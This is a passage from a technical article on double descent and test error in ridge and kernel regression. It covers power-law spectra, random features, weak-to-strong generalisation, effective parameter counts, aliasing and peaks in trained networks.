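Here φ measures how much more the quadratic forms fluctuate than Gaussian ones would, and ρ is the sum of the weak group's total variance and nλ, divided by the largest weak eigenvalue.

For inputs spread uniformly over a sphere in p dimensions, and kernels that depend only on the dot product of two inputs, the bound becomes

√(p^(ℓ−1)/n) + √(n/p^(ℓ+1)),

where ℓ is the whole number closest to log n/log p. It is never worse than p^(−1/4). All polynomials of the same degree on the sphere share one eigenvalue. In 24 dimensions there are 24 directions of degree one, 299 of degree two and 2,576 of degree three, so the test error can peak as n passes each group, as with the separate scales of the sixth case. Misiakiewicz and Saeed simulated three such kernels with p = 24, no penalty and up to 20,000 examples. The measured errors followed the formula closely through several descents,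 even at small n. For p = 24 the theorem guarantees much less, since 24^(−1/4) is 0.45 before any constants.

As with benign overfitting, a relative bound stays useful when the error is tiny. In the power-law example below, the signal term at 1,000 examples is 0.0000025, and a relative bound of 1/√n would determine it to within about 3%.

### Eigenvalues that follow a power law

Suppose that s_k = k^(−a) with a > 1, so that the total variance is finite. Atanasov and colleagues note that the covariances of many image data sets have roughly this form. For small κ we can replace the sum in df1 by an integral and substitute u = κ^(1/a)k:

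df1(κ) = Σ_k 1/(1 + κk^a) ≈ κ^(−1/a) ∫₀^∞ du/(1 + u^a) = Cκ^(−1/a),

with C = (π/a)/sin(π/a). Without a penalty df1(κ) = n, so

κ ≈ (C/n)^a.

The effective ridge therefore falls as n^(−a). Since df2 is the derivative of κ df1(κ), which is now Cκ^(1−1/a), we also have

df2(κ) ≈ (1 − 1/a) df1(κ).

For the minimum-norm fit, df2/n therefore tends to 1 − 1/a, the amplification factor tends to a, and the noise term tends to (a − 1)σ². It has no peak at any sample size and doesn't vanish as n grows. Each new example lets the fit recover roughly one more direction, which offsets the fall in noise per recovered direction.

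The limit depends strongly on how fast the eigenvalues decay. The noise term goes to zero as a approaches 1, where benign overfitting begins. If the eigenvalues decay exponentially, as e^(−k), a similar integral gives df1 − df2 ≈ 1, so the noise term is about (n − 1)σ² and grows without bound as n increases.

A finite list of features brings back the double descent peak. If the power law stops at d features and n < d, the noise term is approximately

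σ² (a − 1 + n/(d − n)).

Atanasov and colleagues use this approximation for the covariance of a network's weights, where the same equation appears. For a = 2 and d = 2n, the approximation gives 2σ², while solving for κ gives 1.90σ².

The table shows the infinite case with a = 2, σ² = 0.01 and a signal whose variance along the k-th direction is 1/k³. Predicting zero gives an excess error of 1.20.

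| n | κ without a penalty | Signal term | Noise term | Excess error | Excess error with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.022 | 0.021 | 0.0090 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 100 | 0.00024 | 0.00024 | 0.0099 | 0.0101 | 0.0033 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000025 | 0.0000025 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0006 |
| 10,000 | 0.000000025 | 0.000000025 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.00013 |

With ten examples a penalty is of almost no use. By 10,000 examples, leaving it out makes the error nearly 80 times larger.

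### Four ways for the error to fall

Statisticians call the exponent a the capacity exponent. The source exponent b describes the target. The signal's variance along the k-th direction is proportional to k^(−(1+2ab)), so the variance beyond the first k directions falls as k^(−2ab). A larger b means a smoother target. The coefficients θᵢ have a finite sum of squares if b > 1/2, and they satisfy the smoothness condition of Cheng and Montanari if b > 1. The table above uses b = 1/2. Randomly oriented coefficients correspond to b = (a − 1)/(2a).

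A minimum-norm fit mostly misses directions beyond about the n-th, which together contribute order n^(−2ab) to the signal term. A strong direction contributes about κ²θ²/s because the fit shrinks it slightly. If b < 1, these contributions come mainly from directions near the n-th and also total order n^(−2ab). If b > 1, the strongest directions contribute most, with a total of order κ², or n^(−2a). The signal term therefore falls as n^(−2a·min(b,1)), and smoothness beyond b = 1 doesn't make it fall faster.

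Now let the penalty shrink with the sample size as λ = n^(−l). If l > a, the penalty is smaller than the effective ridge that sampling noise creates anyway, and it has no effect on the exponents. If l < a, κ is close to λ and df2 is of order n^(l/a). Atanasov and colleagues obtain four regimes, which Cui and co-authors had described in 2021:

| Regime | Penalty | Main source of error | Excess error |
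|---|---|---|---|
| Signal dominated | l > a | lost signal | n^(−2a·min(b,1)) |
| Noise dominated | l > a | label noise | σ², without any decay |
| Ridge dominated | l < a | lost signal | n^(−2l·min(b,1)) |
| Noise mitigated | l < a | label noise | σ² n^(−(1−l/a)) |

A single learning curve can pass through more than one regime. In the numerical example, the error without a penalty first falls as 1/n² because most of it is lost signal, then levels off once the noise term becomes larger, at around 16 examples. A rate fitted only to sample sizes up to ten would therefore not hold at larger ones.

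The best penalty makes the last two rows equal. This happens at l = a/(1 + 2a·min(b,1)), and the error then falls with exponent

2a·min(b,1)/(1 + 2a·min(b,1)).

For a = 2 and b = 1/2, the exponent is 2/3. This agrees with the last column of the numerical table, where ten times as much data divides the error by 4.8. Caponnetto and De Vito showed in 2007 that no method can do better over the whole class of such targets when b ≤ 1.

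### Finite width

A random features model with m hidden units approximates a kernel, because the average of φ(w·u)φ(w·v) over its m random weight vectors w approaches a fixed function of u and v as m grows. Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression*, prove a formula for this model's test error at finite n and m, with a relative error typically of order n^(−1/2) + m^(−1/2), up to logarithms. Their two equations for the effective penalties reduce to the single equation for κ that holds for random projections. Each nonlinear component of the activation has its own eigenvalue in Σ, so the model can learn it once there is enough data, whereas in the fifth case the nonlinear part acted only as noise.

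The proof requires quadratic forms to concentrate for both the inputs' features and the weights' features, which excludes many nonlinear networks. For power-law spectra and m ≥ n, it covers penalties down to n^(−(a+1/12)), which is small enough to include the noise plateau, where the penalty no longer matters.

Let J be the smallest of n, m and λ^(−1/a). This is roughly the number of directions that the fit recovers. Away from the peak at m = n, the exponents found by Defilippis and colleagues amount to

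excess error ~ J^(−2a·min(b,1)) + (J/m) J^(−2a·min(b,1/2)) + σ²J/n.

The first term is the lost signal and the last is the noise, as before. The middle term comes from the random choice of hidden units.

We can read off how many hidden units are enough. At the best penalty, J is n^(1/(1+2a·min(b,1))), and the middle term must not exceed the last. For b ≥ 1/2 this requires

m ≥ n^(1 − a/(1 + 2a·min(b,1))).

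For a = 2 and b = 1/2, the exponent is 1/3. A model trained on a million examples needs about 100 hidden units, up to constant factors, to reach the best rate. An earlier guarantee by Rudi and Rosasco required an exponent of 2/3, or about 10,000 units.

Without noise or a penalty, the opposite can happen, and width can limit a model that has far more hidden units than examples. For m > n, the first two terms are n^(−2a·min(b,1)) and n^(1−a)/m if b > 1/2. The first falls faster, so the second takes over when n reaches about

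m^(1/(1 + 2a·min(b − 1/2, 1/2))).

Atanasov and colleagues call this variance-dominated scaling. When a = 2 and all the signal lies along the strongest direction, the formulas for random projections give an error of about 12/n⁴ for an infinitely wide model and an extra error of 2.5/(nm) for finite width. With m = 1,000,000 hidden units, the two errors are equal at about n = 170 examples. At 1,000 examples, the extra error is about 200 times the infinite-width error, even though the model still has 1,000 hidden units per example.

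As before, averaging networks with different random weights removes this extra error. In simulations with 1,000 hidden units and 10,000 input features, Atanasov and colleagues found that most of the error beyond a certain sample size came from the random weights. Increasing the width also reduces the extra error. But if the weights have a strong power-law structure, with covariance eigenvalues k^(−c) and c > 1, the factor n/(m − n) in the extra error becomes roughly c − 1 + n/(m − n), so some of that error remains even at infinite width.

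### Learning from a weaker teacher

In weak-to-strong generalisation, a student model trained only on a weaker teacher's labels outperforms that teacher. The term comes from experiments in which GPT-2 supervised GPT-4. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the student's error can also fall at a faster rate than the teacher's. Both models use random features. The teacher trains on n true examples, and the student trains on fresh inputs with the teacher's predictions as labels.

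The exponent can improve only if the number of directions the teacher recovers, J_t, exceeds the number the student recovers, J_s. The noise in the teacher's predictions is about σ²J_t/n. If the student has a larger penalty and enough inputs, it removes most of the noise beyond its own J_s directions, leaving about σ²J_s/n.

The numerical example with a = 2 shows this. Let the teacher be the minimum-norm fit, and let the student be infinitely wide with unlimited inputs. The student then multiplies the teacher's coefficient along each direction by sᵢ/(sᵢ + λ), where λ is now the student's penalty. With 1,000 true examples, the teacher's excess error is 0.0100 and the best student's is 0.0009. With 10,000, the teacher's is still 0.0100 and the best student's is 0.0002. With the best penalty, the teacher alone would have reached 0.0006 with 1,000 examples and 0.00013 with 10,000.

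Wu and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. If label noise dominates the teacher's error, a suitable student always has a better exponent, and it can reach the best possible one for b ≤ 1 even when the teacher's error doesn't fall at all. If the teacher already has the best exponent, no student improves on it. The remaining teachers have errors that come mainly from lost signal. A student can have a better exponent than some of them, even with noiseless labels, but only if b > 1/2 and the student is wider than the teacher. This gain comes from correcting the errors of the teacher's random features, so it disappears if the teacher is infinitely wide.

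The theorem for the student's error has an additive bound, which can be much larger than that error. The bound is still sharp enough for some of the targets that both models learn slowly. Wu and colleagues conjecture that a relative bound holds widely. Their simulations, with 20,000 Gaussian features and 25 runs per setting, agreed closely with the predicted errors for all three kinds of teacher.

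*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, by Oliveira and Paquette (2026), sets a limit on how much a student can gain. Here the teacher has m hidden units and unlimited data, so its only error comes from its width. The student is infinitely wide and stops gradient descent early. Scale the target to have variance one, let pᵢ = sᵢθᵢ² be the share of it along direction i, and let κ solve df1(κ) = m. Then

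teacher's error = Σᵢ pᵢ κ/(sᵢ + κ),

student's error ≥ Σᵢ pᵢ (κ/(sᵢ + κ))².

The shares pᵢ add up to one, so the second line is an average of squares, which is at least the square of the average. The student's error is therefore at least the square of the teacher's. If the teacher's error is 1%, the student's can be as low as 0.01%.

Assuming Gaussian universality, Oliveira and Paquette show that a ReLU student on the sphere reaches this order if the target contains only polynomials of a single degree. The student can miss this order if the target mixes degrees, because each degree has its own best stopping time. For power-law spectra, the two lines have exponents 2a·min(b,1/2) and 2a·min(b,1) in m. The exponents are equal when b ≤ 1/2, which again rules out a faster rate for targets this rough. When b ≥ 1, the second exponent is twice the first.

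### Predictions for real data

We cannot check the conditions of any of these theorems for a set of photographs. Researchers instead estimate the eigenvalues and the target's coefficients from a large sample, put them into the formula, and compare the result with measured errors.

Misiakiewicz and Saeed tested the formula on the MNIST digits with three kernels: the neural tangent kernel of a five-layer ReLU network and two Gaussian kernels of different widths. They used no penalty and between 2 and 20,000 training images. The predicted curves matched the average errors over 50 runs. But they estimated the formula's inputs from 25,000 images, more than any of the fits used, so the experiment doesn't show whether the formula can forecast errors from a small data set.

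Defilippis and colleagues used 300 clothing images from FashionMNIST and varied the number of random features. Wu and colleagues tested their student formula on MNIST. In both experiments, the predictions closely matched the results, including near the peak that appears when the penalty is small.

Kernels from trained networks are a harder test, because training adapts the features to the data. Misiakiewicz and Saeed cite 2022 experiments by Wei and co-authors showing that generalised cross-validation is accurate for kernel regression. They also cite earlier studies in which the formula, with estimated eigenvalues, predicted learning curves for trained networks' features. Atanasov and colleagues report similarly accurate predictions for the tangent kernel of a pretrained network. The kernel stays fixed during the regression in these tests, so accurate predictions don't explain how the network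 learned its features.

### Where Gaussian universality fails

Misiakiewicz and Saeed remark that it is easy to construct kernels whose test error doesn't settle near a fixed value at any sample size. Even when the error does settle, the formula can give the wrong value, as happens in one dimension with a very simple kernel.

Let the inputs be uniform between 0 and 1, and let K(u, v) be the smaller of u and v. The eigenvalues are 1/(π²(k − ½)²), a power law with a = 2. The minimum-norm interpolator joins neighbouring training points by straight lines, starting from zero at u = 0 and staying constant after the last point. At a fraction t of the way between two points, the label errors ε₁ and ε₂ change the prediction by (1 − t)ε₁ + tε₂. This change has variance ((1 − t)² + t²)σ², which averages to ⅔σ² over t. The two end intervals contribute different amounts, but their differences from ⅔σ²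 cancel on average, so the expected noise term is exactly ⅔σ² for every n. The formula for Gaussian features with the same covariance gives σ².

The formula is wrong in the other direction for the signal term. If the true coefficients are random with variance one, the target is a Brownian path. The average error between training points is then about 1/(3n), while the formula gives κn, or 1/(4n). The formula therefore gets the rates of both terms right, but their constants stay wrong however large n is.

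The features are uncorrelated after rescaling, but all of them are functions of one number. As the penalty vanishes, qᵢ becomes proportional to L₁L₂/(L₁ + L₂), where L₁ and L₂ are the distances from input i to its two neighbours. Relative to their mean, these distances vary as much among a million inputs as among a hundred. Generalised cross-validation also fails here at λ = 0. If the labels are pure noise, pairs of inputs that nearly coincide dominate its estimate, which grows with n while the true test error stays at 5σ²/3. The close agreement on MNIST suggests that images vary in enough directions for such differences between examples to average out.

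## What the curves say about parameter counts and generalisation

The split of excess test error into squared bias and variance is an algebraic identity, so no experiment can contradict it. The classical trade-off is the further claim that a larger model has less bias and more variance, so an intermediate size is best.

For uncorrelated features with r² = 4 and σ² = 1, the minimum-norm fit has these errors (the last two columns show a measure defined below):

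| d/n | Squared bias | Variance | Excess test error | Effective parameters, training inputs | Effective parameters, new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.1n | 0.11n |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5n | n |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0.9n | 9n |
| 1.1 | 0.03 | 10.3 | 10.4 | n | 10n |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | n | n |
| 10 | 3.24 | 0.47 | 3.71 | n | 0.11n |

Below the interpolation threshold, variance grows with the number of features d, as in the standard textbook account. Above it, adding features lowers the variance and raises the bias, which is the effect that removing features has in the textbook account.

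The latent space model of the second case is harder to reconcile with the bias-variance trade-off. Between d = 2n and d = 10n, its squared bias falls from about 0.025 to 0.007 and its variance from 0.29 to 0.04. If complexity means the number of parameters, the classical claim that greater complexity lowers bias but raises variance is false for this model.

### An effective number of parameters

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that the number of parameters is the wrong horizontal axis. They repeat three experiments by Belkin and colleagues on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, and find that in each one the second descent begins where the experiment switches to a different way of adding parameters.

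This is easiest to see with decision trees. A tree sorts inputs into groups, called leaves, and predicts the average label in each leaf. Belkin and colleagues first gave a single tree more and more leaves. When it could grow no further, they averaged more and more full-sized trees, and counted all the leaves as parameters. Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves per tree and the number of trees separately. The error is U-shaped or levels off as leaves are added to a fixed number of trees, and only falls as more trees of a fixed size are averaged. The peak appears where the experiment switches from adding leaves to adding trees, and switching earlier moves or removes it. The same happens with boosting, which adds small trees one after another to correct the remaining errors. That experiment also switches to averaging once the training error is close to zero.

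In linear regression on random Fourier features, the effect of adding features changes once the number of features d exceeds the number of training examples n, although this is not obvious from the procedure. For d > n, the minimum-norm fit is the same as ordinary least squares on the n principal components of the training feature matrix, so extra features add no fitted coefficients and only improve the components. Curth and colleagues find that test error is U-shaped in the number of components when the number of extra features is fixed, and that it falls as features are added when the number of components is fixed. Alternating several times between adding components and adding extra features produces several peaks.

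All these methods predict with a weighted sum of the training labels,

ŷ(x) = w₁(x)y₁ + … + w_n(x)y_n.

The effective number of parameters for a set of inputs is then

n × the average of w₁(x)² + … + w_n(x)² over the set.

A method that averages the k nearest labels gives each a weight of 1/k, so its effective number of parameters is n/k. Least squares with d < n has an effective number of exactly d on the training inputs. An interpolating linear regression puts all the weight on a training example's own label, so its effective number on the training inputs is n, however many parameters it has. On unseen inputs the weights can be much more spread out. In all three experiments, the effective number on unseen inputs stops rising at the switch, and the test errors form U-shaped curves when plotted against it.

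### Testing the measure on the minimum-norm fit

For the minimum-norm interpolator, the average squared weight on new inputs can be computed from the formula for the fit. The effective number comes out as

tr(Σ̂⁺Σ) ≈ df2/(1 − df2/n),

which is n/σ² times the noise term. So every formula for the noise term in the earlier cases is also a formula for this measure.

With uncorrelated features, let u be the effective number on new inputs divided by n. The excess test error is

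σ²u for d < n,

r²/(1 + u) + σ²u for d > n.

For r² = 4 and σ² = 1, the second line is a U-shaped curve with its minimum of 3 at u = 1. As d grows past n, u falls back from very large values towards zero. The peak is now at the far right, where a classical statistician would expect the most complex model.

The replotting therefore works here, and it shows that the bias in the table rises with d above the threshold because the fit becomes simpler. However, part of the agreement follows from the definition of the effective number u. For weights that don't depend on the labels, u is proportional to the variance that label noise causes, so this variance must rise with u. The bias need not fall as u rises. It does for d > n in this example, but in the latent space model the bias falls between d = 2n and d = 10n even though u drops from about 420 to 63.

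The effective number also doesn't determine the error. At u = 1, the error is 1 for the model with d = n/2 and 3 for the one with d = 2n. In the latent space model with 400 examples, 40 features give an effective number of 44 and a total test error of 0.648, while 4,000 features give an effective number of 63 and a total test error of 0.298.

Curth and colleagues suggest using the measure to choose between models that all have zero training error, since it requires test inputs but no test labels. They give a boosting example where this works. But the measure doesn't account for lost signal. With uncorrelated features and r² = 4, choosing by it would mean using as many features as possible, which gives an error close to 4, while d = 2n gives an error of 3.

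Another objection is that we have to fit each model before we can compute its effective number of parameters. This is true of trees, whose weights depend on the labels, but for linear regression the equation for κ gives the number in advance from Σ and n. The experimenters chose when to switch with trees, whereas in linear regression the switching point is fixed because n examples have only n components. The interpolation threshold is therefore less arbitrary in linear regression than in the other two experiments.

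### Fixed inputs and new inputs

The same group also found a way to keep the trade-off without changing the axis. *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (Curth, 2024) points out that much of classical statistics measured error at the training inputs, with freshly drawn labels, whereas machine learning measures it at new inputs. The classical measure suits a designed experiment, such as a field trial that repeats the same fertiliser doses.

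Test error measured at the training inputs with new labels cannot descend a second time once a model interpolates. Any exact fit has an excess error of σ², as in the second case, and the noise in the new labels adds another σ², so the total is 2σ² for any number of parameters. In a simulation with 100 examples, 50 relevant features and σ = 1/2, Curth found that the error at the training inputs was U-shaped up to 100 features and then constant, while the error at new inputs had the usual peak and second descent.

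The choice of test inputs affects bias even for very simple methods. Suppose the true function is f(x) = x, and the training inputs are 0 and 1. At the training input 0, predicting with the nearest label has no bias, while averaging both labels has a bias of 0.5. At the new input 0.5, the nearest label has a bias of 0.5 in one direction or the other, and the average has none. So the nearest-label method, which is the more complex of the two, has less bias than averaging at the training inputs but more at the new one.

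Curth tested this with 100 examples of a nonlinear function of five inputs. At the training inputs, averaging more neighbours raised the bias and lowered the variance, as the trade-off predicts. At new inputs, increasing the number of neighbours from one to about ten lowered both. Without label noise, the error at new inputs was still U-shaped because the bias itself was U-shaped. This example does not involve overparameterisation.

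The ridge formulas are consistent with this argument, since the amplification factor appears only for new inputs. The argument is convincing about what the classical theory proved, but it explains less of the history, since Vallet, Duin and others measured errors at new inputs and saw the peak decades ago. It also leaves open what to expect at new inputs, where practitioners have long applied the trade-off too. Some applications do repeat their inputs, such as Curth's example of causal inference, where researchers may use a model's predictions at its own training points. Interpolating noisy labels remains harmful in such cases.

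### The peak as aliasing

In *Generalized aliasing explains double descent and informs model design*, Transtrum, Hart and colleagues (2025) propose a different split of the error, based on aliasing in signal processing. If we sample a signal ten times a second, a wave with 11 cycles per second gives the same readings as a wave with one cycle per second. A model that contains only slow waves will therefore fit the fast wave's readings with the slow wave.

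In regression, suppose that the labels are an exact sum of modelled and unmodelled terms, with noise among the unmodelled ones:

y = X_M θ_M + X_U θ_U.

Fitting only the modelled terms gives

θ̂_M = X_M⁺X_M θ_M + X_M⁺X_U θ_U,

where X_M⁺ is the pseudoinverse, the matrix that turns labels into least squares or minimum-norm coefficients. The error in the coefficients has three parts:

- the unmodelled coefficients θ_U, which the fit sets to zero. This part shrinks as the model grows.
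- the part of θ_M that the data can't determine. This part is zero until the features outnumber the independent directions in the data, and never shrinks as the model grows.
- the aliasing term X_M⁺X_U θ_U, which is the unmodelled part of the labels reappearing in the wrong coefficients.

The first two behave like the two sides of the classical trade-off, so any peak must come from aliasing. In the opening example with three data points, the three-feature model turns label noise of +0.5, −0.5 and +0.5 into coefficient errors of −4.5, −5.5 and 5.

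*eGAD! double descent is explained by Generalized Aliasing Decomposition* (Transtrum, Hart and colleagues, 2024, preprint) proves when this can happen. The norm of X_M⁺ is the largest factor by which the fit can stretch a vector of labels. Adding a column to X_M can't lower the norm if the column is linearly independent of the earlier ones, and can't raise it if the column is a linear combination of them. With generic features, the first n columns are independent and every later column depends on them, so the norm peaks at the threshold. In the three-point example, it rises from 1 with two features to about 17 with three, then falls to 0.7 with six.

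This account covers cases where parameter counting fails. The discrete Fourier transform fits n coefficients to n data points, which puts it at the threshold, yet engineers routinely use it on noisy signals. Its columns are perpendicular, so there are no weak directions to amplify the noise. Conversely, the error of a model of alloy energies has several peaks well before the number of parameters reaches the number of data points. The aliasing matrix X_M⁺X_U depends only on the inputs, so we can look for such peaks before collecting any labels.

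But a large norm only shows that some unmodelled signal would be amplified. Whether the actual unmodelled signal is amplified depends on θ_U. Klishin and colleagues note that the method accurately predicts where the peaks are, while their own theory is meant to predict the exact shape of the curve. The random-matrix formulas also give the shape, by averaging over designs. Such an average may mean little for a single structured design, so the aliasing matrix is more useful there.

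### When a network behaves like a linear model

These arguments don't settle what happens in deep networks, which Curth and colleagues deliberately leave out. According to Atanasov and colleagues, the great majority of solvable models of network training are linear in the trained weights. These models are linked to real networks through the lazy regime, in which training changes the weights so little that the network behaves like a linear model with its initial gradient as fixed features. The neural tangent kernel in the fifth case relies on this approximation. A network can reach the lazy regime if it is very wide and its weights are suitably scaled, or if its output is multiplied by a large constant.

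A network with two weights, a and b, shows why the constant α matters. Its output is α(ab − 1)x, both weights start at 1, and the correct output is x. Training keeps a and b equal and stops when ab = 1 + 1/α. The features are the gradients of the output with respect to a and b, which are αbx and αax, so they change in proportion to the weights. With α = 1, the weights and features grow by 41%. With α = 100, they grow by only 0.5%, so linear regression on the initial features approximates the trained network very closely.

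Outside the lazy regime, the features depend on the training labels. Removing one example changes the features of all the others, so the leave-one-out argument no longer applies. Σ also depends on training.

A lazy network also loses much of the benefit of training. In the proportional limit of the fifth case, a target such as x₁x₂ acts as pure noise for fixed random features. A network that trains its first layer can align its hidden units with x₁ and x₂, but the linear theory does not predict how much data this takes or where the test error peaks.

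### Peaks in trained networks

The best-known evidence from trained networks is *Deep Double Descent*, which Nakkiran, Kaplun and co-authors released in December 2019. They trained convolutional networks on images and transformers on translation, and found peaks in test error as they varied the width, the training time and the amount of data. The peaks were clearest when they had corrupted some labels on purpose. They located the threshold by the largest number of examples that a training procedure could fit almost perfectly, rather than by the number of parameters. This number of examples depends on how long training lasts, and *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) notes that the size of double descent does too.

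Researchers disagree about whether the peak matters in practice. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) call double descent an edge case. They observe that it is generally absent from large studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size, and suggest that regularisation and early stopping remove it, as a tuned penalty does in ridge regression. They still consider it worth studying as a test of broader theories.

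A language model's test loss can peak if the model trains on little enough data for long enough. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) first trained small GPT-style transformers on random strings, which offer nothing to learn except the strings themselves. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter, so one with 6.86 million parameters held about 25 million bits. At 704 bits each, that is about 36,000 strings, or one for every 190 parameters. As the data set grew, the test loss rose until the data reached the model's capacity in bits, then dropped rapidly. On real text, the second descent also began when the data exceeded the capacity.

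These models trained for a million steps with 2,048 strings per step, so training on a data set of 36,000 strings repeated each string about 57,000 times. Large language models train under very different conditions. Morris and colleagues mention one with 8 billion parameters and about 7 terabytes of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 3.6 gigabytes, or about 1/2,000 of the size of that text. Even if the text can be compressed tenfold, the model would have to be about 200 times larger to reach the threshold. Another possible explanation for the missing peak is therefore that models like this one are so far below the threshold that making them several times larger doesn't bring them near it.

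The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter isn't universal, however. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.78 bits per parameter in much smaller transformers on a different kind of random data. Both figures measure only what training achieved, so the true capacity could be higher. A parameter count alone therefore can't locate the peak in a language model, even roughly.

Recent evidence from other networks supports the linear theory's prediction that averaging removes the peak. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (Cheng and Spiegel, 2026) compares ordinary training with an approximate Bayesian method, which adds noise to the training steps and averages the predictions of many sets of weights. The ordinary networks had a peak near the interpolation threshold, while the averaged predictions had no pronounced peak. With completely random labels in ten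 classes, the best possible loss is log 10, or about 2.3. The loss of the averaged predictions stayed near this value, while that of the ordinary networks was roughly four times as large at the peak. A single set of weights makes confident predictions from noise, but these predictions differ from one set to another, so averaging makes them less confident.

The second descent is less dependable. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that generate images by learning to remove noise from them. Each of the n training images appears with m different draws of noise, giving nm examples to fit. The paper solves a random features model of this task, in which the test loss starts rising at a width proportional to n, much earlier than its peak at a width proportional to nm. After the peak, the loss falls to a plateau above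 its first minimum. Networks with between 29,000 and 240 million parameters, trained on up to 8,192 photographs of faces, behaved in the same way.

Variance falls after the peak here, as in regression, but the bias keeps growing. For a finite set of images, the denoiser with the lowest loss averaged over all possible noise pulls every noisy picture towards the training images. A larger network gets closer to this denoiser, so it reproduces its training set instead of learning what faces look like in general. In practice m is often around 2,000, so the peak occurs at enormous network sizes and ordinary diffusion models are on the rising part of the curve. Urfin and colleagues found that regularisation removes both the peak and the plateau. With early stopping, the large networks did better than unregularised networks of any size.
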